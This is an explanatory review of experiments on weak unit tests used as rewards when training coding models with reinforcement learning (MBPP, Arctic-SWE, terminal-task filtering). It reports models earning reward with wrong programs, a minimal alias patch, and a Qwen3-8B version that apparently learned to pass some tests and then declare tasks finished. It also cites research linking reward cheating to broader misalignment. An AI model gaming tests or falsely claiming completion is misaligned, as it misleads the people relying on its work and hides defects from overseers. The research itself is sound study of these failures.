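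"False positive" has a mechanical meaning in this experiment, namely a program that passes the original tests and fails the additional ones. On the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Two more model families gave similar results:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
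| Rank correlation with the audit | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong programs | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |

The last row comes from checking every recorded false positive under written rules that a person approved. For the Qwen model, 1,342 of 2,821 records (47.6%) contained truly wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5% because the records cluster by task. In most of the other records, the additional tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, insisted on one convention, or ran out of time. The Llama figure is the least thoroughly checked of the three.

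The leaky version of the Qwen model earned 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened one but scored 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The extra reward therefore mostly reflected easier tests rather than a better or much worse model.

This result does not prove that weak tests are harmless. Training improved both versions by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The hardened tests also reject some correct programs, so the experiment compares two flawed verifiers and provides little evidence of what a perfect one would achieve.

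Zhang also compared the models on just the held-out tasks that the audit flagged as leaky. The hardened Qwen model scored 1.60 points higher than the leaky one, but the leaky DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher than its hardened version. Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the conflicting results don't support a conclusion either way.

### Why the wrong programs did not spread

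The share of rewards that came from false positives showed no clear increase during training. It should have increased if the policies were learning to exploit the tests. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. It was also flat for Llama and fell for DeepSeek.

To see whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models again for 800 steps with three seeds each. None of the 12 runs met the preregistered definition of growth. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weak for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

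Zhang's explanation is that the tests select mistakes the models were already making. On 11 tasks with frequent false positives, Zhang sampled new programs from the models as they were before training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. On nine of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. The trained models also didn't settle on particular wrong programs. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no hard-coded answers or other signs of deliberate cheating.

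The way GRPO compares programs helps to explain this. If a group contains a correct program and a false positive, both get the same advantage, so their rewards don't favor the wrong one. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Such groups were common on the worst tasks, where every passing sample in the audit had been a false positive. On those tasks, only 14.9% of the training groups with both passes and failures contained a program that also passed the additional tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no measured leakiness.

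So the reward pushed the policy towards wrong programs on some tasks, but this had no measurable effect in 400 to 800 steps. One reason may be that the mistakes have little in common, so the policy doesn't learn a pattern that is rewarded on many tasks.

### Loose tests in repository tasks

Repository tasks give models more opportunities for such habits, because a patch can fix the case in the bug report and ignore the general problem. In their work on Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues looked for tests that reward such patches. They started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and kept 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the gold patch.

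A language model with access to the gold patch, the tests and a shell then wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task, working from the issue alone. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), such a patch earned the full reward. This is a lower limit, because the search can miss wrong patches that would pass. The model also wrote correct patches that differed from the gold patch, and it classified the tests of another 3,143 tasks (17.6%) as too strict.

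One issue was a request to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType` in Amaranth, a hardware-design library. The wrong patch kept the old class and added one line giving it a second name, and it passed all 20 tests. In the image library Pillow, a function that should invert black-and-white images was crashing. The only test that affected the reward called the function without checking the result, so a patch could pass by returning the image unchanged.

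Liu and colleagues first compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed their whole review with training on 7,500 that had mostly failed it. The set that passed led at all five checkpoints they compared. But the rejected tasks had many kinds of defects, including unfair tests and gold patches that didn't fix the issue, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of loose tests.

### The same tasks with stronger tests

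The next experiment did isolate the tests. A model rewrote the loose suites, with instructions to require only what followed from the issue or the project's established behaviour. A rewritten suite was kept only if the gold patch passed it and the original code failed it, which was the case for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. For example, the tool doccmd was supposed to process whole directories, but one wrong patch looked only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst`. The new tests include a file with a different ending that the user has configured.

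Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. They measured both models on 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with four attempts at each. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% at step 200. The other model's best score up to step 350 was 55.5%, and it was behind at every checkpoint they compared. The untrained model scored 47.4% under slightly different sampling settings.

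The weaker model looked better during training. By step 250, it had "mastered" 40.9% of its tasks, meaning that all eight rollouts in a group had passed. The other model, which was graded more strictly, had mastered only 29.0%. Part of that 11.9-point gap must come from the grading, but the two policies had also learned different things by then, so the gap doesn't measure how many of the passes were false.

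The main weakness is that most of the paper's comparisons use a single seed. Liu and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as normal variation between runs of the same recipe. The 3.6-point gap between 59.1% and 55.5% is larger than that, but single checkpoints vary more than averages do. In another of their runs, scores moved between 56.5% and 62.0% within 160 steps. The lead at every checkpoint is more convincing than any one score, although checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

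It is also unclear how good the new tests are. Liu and colleagues later added a check that a known wrong patch passes the old suite and fails the new one, but they had run it on only 20 tasks. They also do not report how often the new tests reject correct patches that differ from the gold patch. The model improved despite any errors that remained in the tests.

### Removing bad terminal tasks

Filtering tasks is simpler than repairing their tests. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) filters TMax, a collection of about 15,000 generated command-line tasks. A language model checked each task for weak tests, instructions that didn't match the tests, and other defects, and found at least one problem in more than 60% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 then tried each remaining task twice, and the team dropped those it never solved, which left about 3,500.

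Training on this smaller set helped more than training on the full collection. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average improvement from training was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

This supports the case for better verifiers, but less directly than the Arctic-SWE experiment does. The filter removed tasks that were too hard or broken as well as those with weak tests. The results for the full collection come from the TMax team's own report, and the two teams ran their sandboxes differently. The comparison also uses the full collection rather than 3,500 random tasks, so it can't separate the benefit of removing bad tasks from other effects of training on a smaller set.

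The same paper has a more direct example of harm. The team trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on unfiltered tasks from another collection, TermiGen, with partial credit for passing some of the tests. One version had first learned from a narrow set of example solutions. Its reward rose and it got better at similar tasks, but it got worse on other benchmarks. It had apparently learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. The other version had first learned from more, and more varied, examples, and training with the same faulty reward improved its results on the other benchmarks.

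### Why MBPP and Arctic-SWE seem to disagree

| | Zhang, MBPP | Liu and colleagues, Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Task | Write one short function | Fix a bug in a project, in up to 100 turns |
| Tasks known to have loose tests | 77 of 250 for the main model | All 4,889 |
| Improvement with the better tests | About 2 points | About 12 points by step 200 |
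| Cost of the weaker tests | 0.20 points, at most 0.75 | At least 3.6 points |
| Evidence | Five seeds per model | Apparently one run per test suite |

The two results may conflict less than they seem to from the scores. At its best, the Arctic-SWE model trained with weak tests had gained about 30% less than the other model had by step 200. Training improved Zhang's models so little that a loss of 0.75 points, the upper bound, would be a similar proportion of their gain. The most likely loss in Zhang's experiment is about 10%, but the data can't rule out 30%.

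The share of loose tasks probably accounts for an important part of any real difference. In Zhang's main experiment, about 15% of rewards went to false positives, and about half of those programs were wrong, so around 7% of rewards went to confirmed wrong code. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks that a wrong patch could pass for their comparison. In a typical training set, where about 30% of tasks have this problem, stronger tests might help much less.

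Training length explains less. Zhang found no increase in false positives even after 800 steps, and the Arctic-SWE model trained with stronger tests was already ahead at the first checkpoint compared.

Longer tasks plausibly make weak tests more harmful, because a large change can be wrong in more ways that a few tests don't cover. *SpecBench* found large gaps between scores on visible and hidden tests in big programming projects. But nobody has trained the same model on short and long tasks with equally weak tests. The model's size could also matter, since a larger model may find more shortcuts. In the TermiGen result, however, the better-prepared model was less likely to take shortcuts.

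Both experiments involve persistent errors, so the distinction between random and persistent errors doesn't fully explain their different results. The difference could also depend on how many tasks reward the same mistake. A policy that learns to fix only the example in a bug report can earn rewards in many projects, whereas the gaps in MBPP's tests reward unrelated mistakes. This explanation is a guess, because Liu and colleagues' data don't show which shortcuts their policy learned.

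Loose tests can also limit what a model learns without teaching it anything bad. When all eight rollouts pass, the group gives no training signal, even if half of the patches are wrong. Arctic-SWE also stops using a task after such a group. The run with weak tests therefore dropped many more tasks, presumably including some that the model couldn't yet solve. Zhang's experiment kept all its tasks. Measuring the effect of dropping tasks would require repeating the Arctic-SWE comparison without removing tasks that all eight rollouts pass.

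### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

A bad reward might change more than a model's coding ability. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat for rewards can become misaligned more broadly, and so behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests.

Zhang argues that ordinary weak-test errors may not have this effect, because the broader change seems to depend on the model cheating. A model that rewrites the grading program could recognise that as dishonest, whereas one that forgets about repeated numbers and happens to pass has made an honest mistake. Rewarding that mistake may make the model a little worse at programming without teaching it that deception works. Zhang's experiment didn't measure misalignment, so it didn't test this argument.

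Many of the loose repository tasks fall between these cases. The one-line patch for Amaranth could result from a misreading of the request or from deliberate use of a second name to satisfy the tests. Both earn the same reward, and the test results can't show which behavior the training is reinforcing.
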